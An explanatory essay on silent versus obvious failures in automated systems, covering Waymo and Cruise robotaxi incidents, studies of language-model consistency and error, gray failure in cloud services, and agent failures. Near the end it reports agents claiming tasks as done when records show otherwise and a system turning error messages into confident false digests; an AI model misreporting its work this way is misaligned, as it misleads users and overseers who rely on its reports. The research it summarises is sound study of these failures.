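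A car can also get trapped at the boundary of its domain. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a Waymo car that was returning to its depot and pulled over in a coned-off area near a freeway on-ramp. Its only way out was the freeway, where Waymo's cars then drove only with a human at the wheel. Other vehicles, some with human drivers, followed it into the closed road. Six Waymo cars ended up there, and a roadside team had to clear them.

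### Broken parts and missing abilities

Car engineers have separate safety standards for two sources of danger. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, where an electrical or electronic system does not do what its designers specified. ISO 21448 covers the hazards that remain when everything works as designed. These arise because the specification left something out or the sensors and software are not good enough for the situation.

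A camera can cause either kind of failure. If its cable breaks, the picture disappears. A simple check for missing data can detect this malfunction, report a fault and make the car pull over. If low sun dazzles a working camera, the picture still arrives on time and in the right format, and the software processes it as designed but may miss a pedestrian. ISO 21448 calls the low sun a triggering condition because it turns a weakness in the system into dangerous behaviour.

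CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) describes two failures in Phoenix in which the cars kept going. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup's front end stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car made the same mistake and hit the pickup too. Neither car had a passenger. A spare computer running the same software would probably not have helped, since it would have made the same prediction.

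Engineers can list the ways each part of a car breaks, but they can't list every odd situation the car might meet on the road. ISO 21448 therefore sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers test to find the unknown hazardous ones and then try to make them safe, but they can never be sure that none remain.

A malfunction can be subtle, as with the drifted thermostat, which had a broken part and gave no signal. A system with nothing broken can also fail hard when it lacks the ability to handle a situation. In the blackout, Waymo's cars recognised that the situation was difficult and stopped to ask for help.

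### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major roads. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The company programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When the software has low confidence about how to proceed, the car contacts a remote worker, who can advise on the safest action but does not steer. The car then usually goes ahead.

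*Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage, says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars could evidently handle dark signals most of the time, but they sometimes asked for confirmation first. With so many signals out at once, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited for replies at intersections with their hazard lights blinking.

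A backlog like this can build up quickly. If requests arrive at a rate *a* and staff can answer them at a rate *c*, then whenever *a* is larger than *c*, the backlog after a time *t* is

backlog = (a − c) × t

and a car that joins the queue has to wait for backlog / *c*. With invented numbers, say that staff can answer 10 requests a minute. On a normal day 2 arrive each minute, and cars rarely wait. If a blackout raises this to 15, the queue grows by 5 cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Each car is doing exactly what it did the day before.

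The formula doesn't account for waiting cars blocking those behind them, which may then need help as well. Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. He also suggests that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

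Experts who spoke to Axios suspected another cause, a loss of mobile phone coverage that cut the cars off from the remote staff. Waymo mentioned only the backlog. Both explanations could be true, and either problem could leave a car waiting without an answer.

Waymo suspended the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had heard that Waymos were blocking some emergency vehicles and had called the company's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Tow truck operators said they spent hours towing the cars away. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

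This was a hard failure, obvious to anyone on the street. When one car reaches a dark signal, a short pause to ask staff is a sensible precaution and delays few people. The pauses became a hazard because many cars needed the same staff at once. The shutdown rule on Ariane 5 had a similar weakness, since it suited only one unit failing at a time.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions, so a wrong one is more likely to go through. Longer persistence filters on spacecraft involve the same trade-off.

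### Between the cones

Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records failures the following spring. In six separate events on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

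Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo through roadworks on Highway 101 that month. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away," he says in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he recalls seeing construction signs, lights and police in the distance and thinking he and his fiancée were going to die. Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

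According to the recall notice, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other, unspecified freeway hazards, or both. If the software doesn't recognise the zone, the rest of the car's systems treat the lane as open and have no basis for raising an alarm. If it recognises the zone but ranks another danger higher, the car has information that could trigger a warning. The second case resembles the car that detected the flood and drove on, or the agent that noted an embargo and broke it.

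The June recall covered 3,871 cars. New software recognized construction zones better, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also let remote staff help more when a car entered a zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the notice, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says* dates the return to July.

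The fix was not enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, citing a later recall notice. On 5 November, three cars entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break, which officers were running so that debris could be removed. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to stop anyone from passing and keep the road ahead clear. The Waymo tried to get around them and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers blocked it with their vehicles and it then stayed behind them.

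Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before he encountered one. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because he thought they probably didn't want him to pass. A manoeuvre like this may be a distribution shift for driving software, but the car can still change lanes and pass slower vehicles competently, so it could overtake the police.

On 6 November, Waymo made a change to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off freeway lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction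 zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them. On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 cars over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on a remedy at the end of the month. In the meantime, as with the floods, it narrowed the operational design domain, this time by removing freeways.

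### Why no fault code appeared

A fault code appears only when a check fails, and nothing here would have caused the usual checks, such as range tests and watchdog timers, to fail. The June notice does not cite a broken part as the cause. Like the agent in CoinRun, the machine was skilfully doing the wrong thing, in this case driving down a lane full of construction workers.

To catch the actual mistake, a check would have to establish whether the lane was closed. If the closure is not on any map, the car has to rely on its own perception software, which may have missed the cones. A list of planned closures is a better check because it does not depend on the car's perception. Waymo's June changes included better identification of planned construction zones, but a police traffic break may start without notice and so not appear on any list.

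The limits of the operational design domain are hard to enforce for the same reason. A car can easily compare its position with a map and the weather with a list of approved conditions. But if a situation on an approved road is beyond its abilities, the car will head for a minimal risk condition only if its software detects that something is wrong. Otherwise it will keep going, even though it could stop safely.

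Waymo's other recent recalls also involve cars that kept going when they should have waited. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo updated the software, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations now under investigation came after the company said it had deployed the fix. The article also describes a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car was missing some information, as in a malfunction, even though every part was working.

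### The Cruise collision

Stopping does not always end the danger, because a car may move again to reach a safer place. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and responded as usual by pulling over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet before the car stopped again.

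Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition after a minor collision. Here it was the most dangerous thing the Cruise car could do, and it should have stayed in the lane. In the blackout, the cars were wrong to stay where they were. A fixed rule for where to stop would fail in one of these cases, and choosing correctly requires the understanding of the scene that the Cruise car lacked.

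The pull-over was a safety procedure, and the software carried it out as planned. The failure was subtle and began after the car had visibly stopped. According to CNN, state and federal agencies found that Cruise had not been forthcoming about the incident, including the fact that the car had dragged her. Cruise lost its permits to test in California, stopped testing nationwide and recalled its software. General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024.

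### The crash record

These incidents come from a fleet with a good overall record. Waymo finds that its cars are involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer serious ones than comparable human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The number of crashes can still rise as the fleet grows. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. But the newspaper's analysis of federal data shows that their crash rate per million miles is falling.

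Entries into closed lanes are also rare compared with the number of trips. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, or nearly 3 million in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The 11 entries reported in that time amount to about one for every 260,000 rides. But most rides probably don't use a freeway, so the rate for freeway rides must be higher, and the count includes only the entries Waymo knows about.

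The crash figures are weak evidence about either kind of failure. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its cars entered closed lanes in the autumn, so those incidents do not raise its crash rate, however close the cars came to the workers. A stalled car that delays an ambulance does not raise it either. Waymo had also offered freeway rides for only about a year, with interruptions, when California barred them, so freeway driving is probably a small part of the record.

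## How repeatable the failures of capable systems are

In Phoenix, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup a few minutes apart because their software made the same wrong prediction. This repeatability helps engineers fix the fault. They can replay the recorded scene through the software to reproduce the failure, change the software until the prediction is right, and then keep the scene as a test for every later version. The Ariane 5 fault was just as repeatable, since the same flight path would have caused the same overflow every time.

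Rerunning a scene to check for a fault doesn't work well when the fault appears in one attempt out of fifty. If the rerun goes well, the engineer can't tell whether the last change fixed the fault or the fault just didn't occur this time. Even a system that performs well on average is a problem if nobody can predict how the next run will go. Simple machines have such faults too, for instance when a wire is loose, but designers of critical equipment try hard to keep them out of the software. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that US regulators require flight-critical software to run deterministically.

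### Two meanings of "unpredictable"

People call a system "unpredictable" when its output differs between identical attempts, and also when its output is stable but nobody can say in advance which inputs it will get wrong. These two problems need different remedies.

Language models vary between attempts mainly because the program draws each word at random, using the confidences from softmax as the odds. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the program always takes the likeliest word. Even then, the output isn't perfectly repeatable. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a system for checking contracts against company policies, reports that identical requests at temperature zero still led to different decisions. Rabanser and colleagues list rounding as one cause. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order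 can depend on how busy the server is. If two words are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that word.

*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) shows the other kind of unpredictability. It tested models on Scrum, a method for managing software projects. Each model's total score varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.58 percentage points, but a model this stable can still get particular questions wrong systematically, for example by misreading restrictive wording. A stable total also doesn't prove that each answer is stable, because a question that changes from right to wrong can offset one that changes from wrong to right. Changes of wording fall between the two kinds of unpredictability, which is why Zhou and colleagues asked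 each question in 15 ways.

Rabanser and colleagues measured both kinds in agents. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's consistency score is

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 for five successes out of five, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. Even the newest models were only modestly consistent, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more. But five failures out of five also score 1, so a weak model can look consistent on tasks that are far beyond it.

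They also asked the agents to rate their own confidence after each task. In simulated customer service, newer models' ratings separated successes from failures better than older models' ratings did. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web pages and files, the ratings had not noticeably improved, so operators still could not use them to choose which runs to check.

### Splitting an error into bias and variance

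Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know how much of a model's error is consistent. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average output and the target. Variance measures how far the individual outputs scatter around their average. The researchers then define

error-incoherence = variance / error

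which is 0 if the system always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if its errors are pure scatter around the right answer.

Two hypothetical systems should each score 1 on a task. System A always scores 0.6. System B scores 1.0 on half its runs and 0.2 on the other half, in no particular order.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bias² | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.4² = 0.16 |
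| Variance | 0 | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| Error | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.5 |

In a test log with a pass mark of 0.9, system A fails every run. System B gets perfect scores on some runs and bad scores on others, and someone who runs it only once has an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. Five passes in a row after an attempted repair would be decent evidence that the repair worked, since an unrepaired system B would pass five times in a row only one time in 32.

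Rarer faults take much more testing to find. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) warns that a prompt can look free of failures after a few samples and still have a real failure rate. If the rate is 2 percent, ten samples will all pass 82 percent of the time. It takes about 150 clean runs to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 2 percent.

Both systems could fail subtly, since neither gives a warning with its low scores. But two runs of system B disagree half the time, so a comparison like the one in Schneider's fail-stop processor would often detect a problem. Two runs of system A always agree, so the same comparison would miss its errors. A consistent error is therefore harder to catch while the system is in use, though it is easier to fix once someone knows about it.

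### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. The researchers generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and sampled three answers with each set, so the variance on those questions includes the effect of changing the examples.

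The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. It was also higher in software tasks when the model took more actions.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each science question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was considerably more incoherent, although about equally accurate. This still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence. A question may have short plausible arguments for only one or two of its possible answers, but long ones for more of them. And when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

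Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more accurate on questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy general knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

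### Why a more accurate model can score as less coherent

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue that the measure can produce a trend like this on its own. They used the original study's code to score made-up answers. A model that gave the right answer 8 times out of 9 had an error-incoherence of 1.000, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer 8 times and the right answer once scored only 0.125.

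In the first case, the model's usual answer is correct, so the bias is zero and the formula counts the single slip as variance. For answers that consist of one letter, the score over a whole test is roughly

error-incoherence ≈ answers that differ from the model's usual one / answers that differ from the correct one

Suppose two invented models answer ten questions ten times each:

| | Small model | Large model |
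|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 4 | 0 |
| Other questions | 6, each right 8 times out of 10 | 10, each right 9 times out of 10 |
| Answers that differ from the usual one | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 52 | 10 |
| Error-incoherence | 23% | 100% |

The large model makes a fifth as many mistakes and changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is more than four times as high.

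Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same held for the science questions.

The two sets of results are compatible. Hägele and colleagues explain in their blog post about the study that they mainly care about what errors look like, not how often they occur. Larger models can vary less overall while scatter makes up a larger share of their remaining error. An engineer would then have fewer failures to deal with, but a larger share of them would be hard to reproduce. The data don't support the stronger claim that larger models behave more erratically.

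Variation is also not always a fault. A sensible person may answer differently on two occasions because the question is ambiguous or because they don't care about the answer, as Graham and colleagues note. To rule out both explanations, they wrote 175 short questions with clear-cut or high-stakes answers. One is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into mutually incompatible positions.

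Sixteen standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on insecure code averaged about 2.4, and it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers to "Who are you?" The test flags only glaring contradictions, so it doesn't show that the standard models are fully consistent. But the results suggest that ambiguity and indifference account for some of the variation in other tests.

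### Industrial accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues take their results to suggest that when very capable AIs fail on long, hard tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the outcome many researchers worry about, in which an AI consistently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In a blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

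They give two reasons to expect this. Making a language model work steadily towards any goal takes a great deal of training. Small variations also build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and correcting them is often impossible in the real world because many actions can't be undone.

The researchers don't conclude that such systems would be safe. They think checking what developers reward in training becomes relatively more important, since a model may pursue a badly chosen goal quite consistently. The CoinRun network, for example, pursued a wrong goal, and its error was mostly bias, so a second attempt would usually have ended the same way.

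*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post by RobertM, argues that most of the experiments show coherence staying the same or improving with size. RobertM also argues that the share of error that comes from variance is a poor measure of danger. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, though its errors are tiny and it could be extremely capable. Yet a broken model would count as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same answer. He also argues that the bias in the small-network experiment came from a lack of ability, so it is weak evidence about a system that can do the task but has a different goal.

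One of the researchers replied under the post, agreeing with some of this and saying that the word "coherence" had caused confusion because the study looked only at whether errors are consistent across samples. The current paper calls the measure "error-incoherence", where the abstract of the conference version has "incoherence". The revised blog post describes the relationship with size as "inconsistent" and the effect of length as the most robust finding, but still presents the results as "a piece of evidence" for the industrial-accident view.

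The experiments show that errors on long tasks are often scattered, which makes the kind of accident the researchers describe plausible. They are much weaker evidence about whether models have wrong goals, because a wrong answer to a chemistry question usually reflects missing knowledge, and a model hiding a goal would have little reason to get the question wrong.

### Humanity's First Exam

Models are also inconsistent on tasks that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them in the foreground of a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the results show whether a model that answers one correctly also answers the others correctly.

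The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on single tries and solved every family of variants at least once. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their scores fell to an average of 85.8 percent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4. Weaker models lost far more. Among 12 models that the researchers highlight, the lowest consistent score was 18.6 percent, although each of the 12 solved at least 98.5 percent of the families at least once.

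These figures overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose questions where a failure would look absurd. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that models made significant progress over the previous six months.

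*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) calls a task "absent" if the model never solves it, "brittle" if the model solves it with some wordings or on some attempts but not others, and "reliable" if the model always solves it. For the five best models, no task family on the exam was absent and about 14 percent were brittle. An ordinary benchmark score is the same for a model that always fails on 3 percent of tasks and one that fails on 3 percent of attempts at every task.

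A model that fails a question in a brittle family won't necessarily get it right on another try. It might answer three of the four variants correctly every time and the fourth wrongly every time. It would then have solved the family at least once, but repeating the fourth question would not help. About 73 percent of all wrong answers on the exam involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

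### When retries and votes help

Repeating a task and combining the results removes scatter and leaves consistent errors alone. Hägele and colleagues showed this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and the bias stayed the same. For the invented system B, averaging *E* independent runs gives

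error = 0.16 + 0.16 / E

Sixteen runs cut the error from 0.32 to 0.17, but no number of runs gets it below 0.16. System A's error is 0.16 regardless of the number of runs.

A majority vote can even make things worse. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question nine times, independently, and the majority decides:

| Chance of being right on one try | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
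| 70% | 90% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 0% | 0% |

With more than two possible answers, the right one may win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered, but it loses if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

How often a system succeeds several times in a row indicates whether voting across runs is likely to help. *PolicyGuard* combines a language model with explicit rules, and the complete system was right on 93.4 percent of single runs. If its errors had been spread evenly and at random, it would have been right ten times out of ten only about 51 percent of the time. It actually did so 92.1 percent of the time, so nearly all its errors were repeatable. Voting would barely improve it, but its developers can find and fix those errors.

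Retrying, unlike voting, requires a way to recognise success. If each try has a 40 percent chance of success, three independent tries have a 78 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer, and a reliable test, such as a good set of unit tests for a program, can identify it. Without a test, nobody knows which of the three answers to keep. Retrying doesn't help when the fault is in the data, as with the revenue file that lost half its rows, because every try uses the same incomplete data. Neither retrying nor voting works for actions that can only be taken once, such as deleting a database.

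Asking several models may not correct a consistent error, because different models often err on the same questions. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail at matching people's answers on the same experiments. A panel of models can therefore have common-mode faults, like two processors that run the same faulty code.

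A model can also stop when its answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues' remedy, which has a model answer twice, turned many of GPT-5's subtle failures into hard ones, but it could not catch the errors that GPT-5 repeated.

Some consistent errors do show up if the second question differs from the first. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven models' probability estimates fit together. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 30 percent, and the chance of a late train at 50 percent in rain and 10 percent otherwise. The overall chance of a late train should then be

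0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22 percent

If the model answers 40 percent when asked directly, at least one of its estimates is wrong, even if it repeats all of them every time. Two of the models were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average. Others had inconsistencies that persisted across rewordings of the questions, so further sampling would not remove them. The size of the gap was still a useful warning, because within every model, answers with a large gap had two to five times the error of consistent answers.

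## How each kind of failure is noticed, and how long that takes

The silent period is the time between the start of a failure and the moment someone notices it. It is usually short when the system halts, but a subtle failure can go unnoticed for weeks because the signs that operators watch still look normal.

Suppose an agent copies the totals of incoming invoices into a company's accounts, 20 records an hour, day and night. One day the agent crashes. Another time, an update to the program that reads the invoices makes the agent record the amount before tax instead of the total. An operator would see this:

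| What the operator checks | After the crash | After the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Missing | On time |
| Log | An error code, then nothing | "Completed" after every invoice |
| Queue of waiting invoices | Stops moving and grows | Moves normally |
| New records in the accounts | None | The usual number, with wrong amounts |

Only the last row reveals the faulty update, and only to someone who compares a record with its invoice.

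### The cost of delay

The damage grows with time:

records affected = records per hour × hours until the repair

If the agent processes 20 records an hour, crashes ten times in a month and takes an hour to repair each time, 10 × 1 × 20 = 200 records are left unprocessed. If the faulty update runs for ten days before someone finds it, 240 × 20 = 4,800 records are wrong. Someone would have to find and fix the update within ten hours for it to affect no more records than the ten crashes.

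The 200 unprocessed invoices are still in the queue, and the agent can process them once it is running again. The 4,800 wrong records are already in the accounts, and people may have paid bills because of them. A fault that affected only one invoice in 20 would produce 240 wrong records in the same ten days, but someone would have to check all 4,800 records to find them.

A crash has this advantage only if somebody responds to it. Ten crashes that each lasted a day would also leave 4,800 records unprocessed. A day's delay is usually acceptable for an invoice, but not for heating a house in a hard frost.

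### Gray failure

A large computer system usually has a program that monitors its machines, but this program can report that all is well while users are having problems. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) studies this in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. It defines a gray failure as one in which at least one user of the system observes a problem but the system's own monitor does not. The user can be a person or another program.

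| | The monitor sees no problem | The monitor sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **The user sees no problem** | No failure | An early warning, or a false alarm |
| **The user sees a problem** | Gray failure | A crash or other failure that the system can start to repair |

In the simplest case, one part of a server handles requests and another sends heartbeats (regular signals that the server is running). If the first part gets stuck, the heartbeats continue and the monitor detects no failure. In one kind of Azure incident, a fault such as a driver bug caused severe network problems for customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent). The heartbeats kept arriving because they reached the monitor by a route that did not use the virtual machine's own network connection. Repair began only after a customer complained.

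Spare equipment can make a gray failure more likely. A data centre connects its servers through several interchangeable switches, and if one crashes, the network sends traffic through the others. A switch that silently drops an occasional packet still counts as working, so it keeps receiving traffic. Suppose a request makes one server query *m* others, and each query passes through one of *n* switches at random. The chance that the request uses a particular switch is

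1 − ((n − 1) / n)^m

or 99.4 percent with 20 switches and 100 queries. One bad switch can therefore delay nearly every request, and each additional switch is one more that might go bad.

Automatic repair can also spread the problem. One Azure storage server was short of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that decided where to store data. The program kept sending data to the server, which crashed, restarted and received more. Eventually a check took the server out of service for restarting too often. This put more load on the remaining servers, and more of them failed in the same way. Each crash was a hard failure and got a prompt response, but restarting the server didn't fix the shortage.

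Many gray failures end in a crash. For example, a program with a memory leak gradually uses up the computer's memory and slows down, so users notice the problem before the monitor detects it.

Huang and colleagues write that, in their experience, gray failure causes most cloud incidents, though they don't give a count. They recommend monitors that measure something closer to what users experience, for instance by sending test messages between servers. Seven years later, Li and Huang (2024) were still presenting case studies from Azure in a talk also titled *Gray Failure*.

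A user who can't connect will complain sooner or later, but the user who received the agent's revenue total of 32,000, computed from half the rows, had no reason to. In the table above, that total would count as "no failure", because neither the user nor the monitor saw a problem.

### Twenty-two incidents in one agent system

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in one agent system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner the results as chat messages. In each incident, the system was failing for between 13 hours and 60 days while its automatic indicators looked normal. A person reading the output caught about 70 percent of the failures. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks all kept passing through most of the incidents.

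The 60-day failure came from the operating system, not a language model. The system had refused a backup job access to an external disk. It also refused the operators' investigative tools access, and these returned empty results, which the operators recorded as normal in their diagnosis. Wu elsewhere calls these 60 days an investigation, so somebody must have known about the failure for part of that time. The silent period, measured until someone noticed, was probably shorter than 60 days.

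In the 13-hour incident, the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name that the underlying software reserves for control instructions. With text in that file, the model answered every message with a bare acknowledgement, which another component removed before delivery. Each component was working as designed, but the user got no replies. As with a silently dropped tool call, nothing signaled the failure.

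How long a failure went unnoticed depended on where the fault was, not on how complicated the code was. Wu writes that none of the parts that failed was complex. The failures that went unnoticed longest came from mismatches between simple parts, the operating system's permissions and the monitoring itself, where no tests ran. In one case, 67 checks passed for months because they were running an empty piece of code.

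Wu also reports that finding these failures took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them. Almost all the hours before the repair would then count as silent in the cost formula, so a faster repair would save very few records.

The data cover one system over eight weeks. Its operators, Wu and the AI model Claude, classified the incidents themselves, and no independent person checked the classification. Claude also drafted the paper. Wu includes only failures that someone eventually discovered, so any longer-running failures that nobody had noticed yet are missing. Failures that the tests caught are also missing, because they never became silent incidents. The 70 percent figure therefore doesn't show that a reader catches more failures than tests do in general. It may also reflect an unusually attentive owner, who spends half an hour a week reading the system's output.

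### Fail-plausible

In four of the 22 incidents, the system turned an error into a believable story. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". In one case, it happened in five steps:

1. A malformed character in some text from the web cut off a request halfway.
2. The server rejected the request with an error message.
3. A logging function wrote that message to the channel that carried the data, so the system stored it as if it were data.
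4. A language model, which was supposed to find common themes in the owner's notes, received a collection of error messages.
5. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest.

In this case the language model turned missing data into wrong data, which is the reverse of what a checksum does. The most important repair was to send the logging function's messages to a separate channel.

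In another of the four stories, a model that wrote an evening digest received a correct list of relevant research papers and inferred from it that the owner's project had been released. It then announced the release of a version whose number existed only in the project's internal records.

Wu considers fail-plausible behaviour specific to systems with language models, but an ordinary script produced one of the four examples. When the model call in a weekly review failed, the script presented some leftover headings as the review and recorded that the model had written it. The result was plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. A simple program can therefore fail this way if someone has written a fallback that fills the usual template, while a language model can do it without such a fallback, on almost any subject.

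### False success

Wu's list contains only hidden failures, so it can't show how often agents hide one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured this by comparing agents' reports with the records. A false success is a task that the agent reports as done when the records show it wasn't. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

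The first set of data was 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. The second was 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, where agents use personal apps for things like email, payments and music:

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customers | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail customers | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
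| Telecom customers | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Personal apps | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | n/a |

These are shares of the failures, and most of the customer-service runs succeeded. Of all 9,876 runs, about 6 percent were false successes.

The 76 percent figure for personal apps covers only runs in which the agent reported success or failure. Advani left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped partway and reported nothing. Most people would call those hard failures, and counting them would lower the share of false successes to about 29 percent. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

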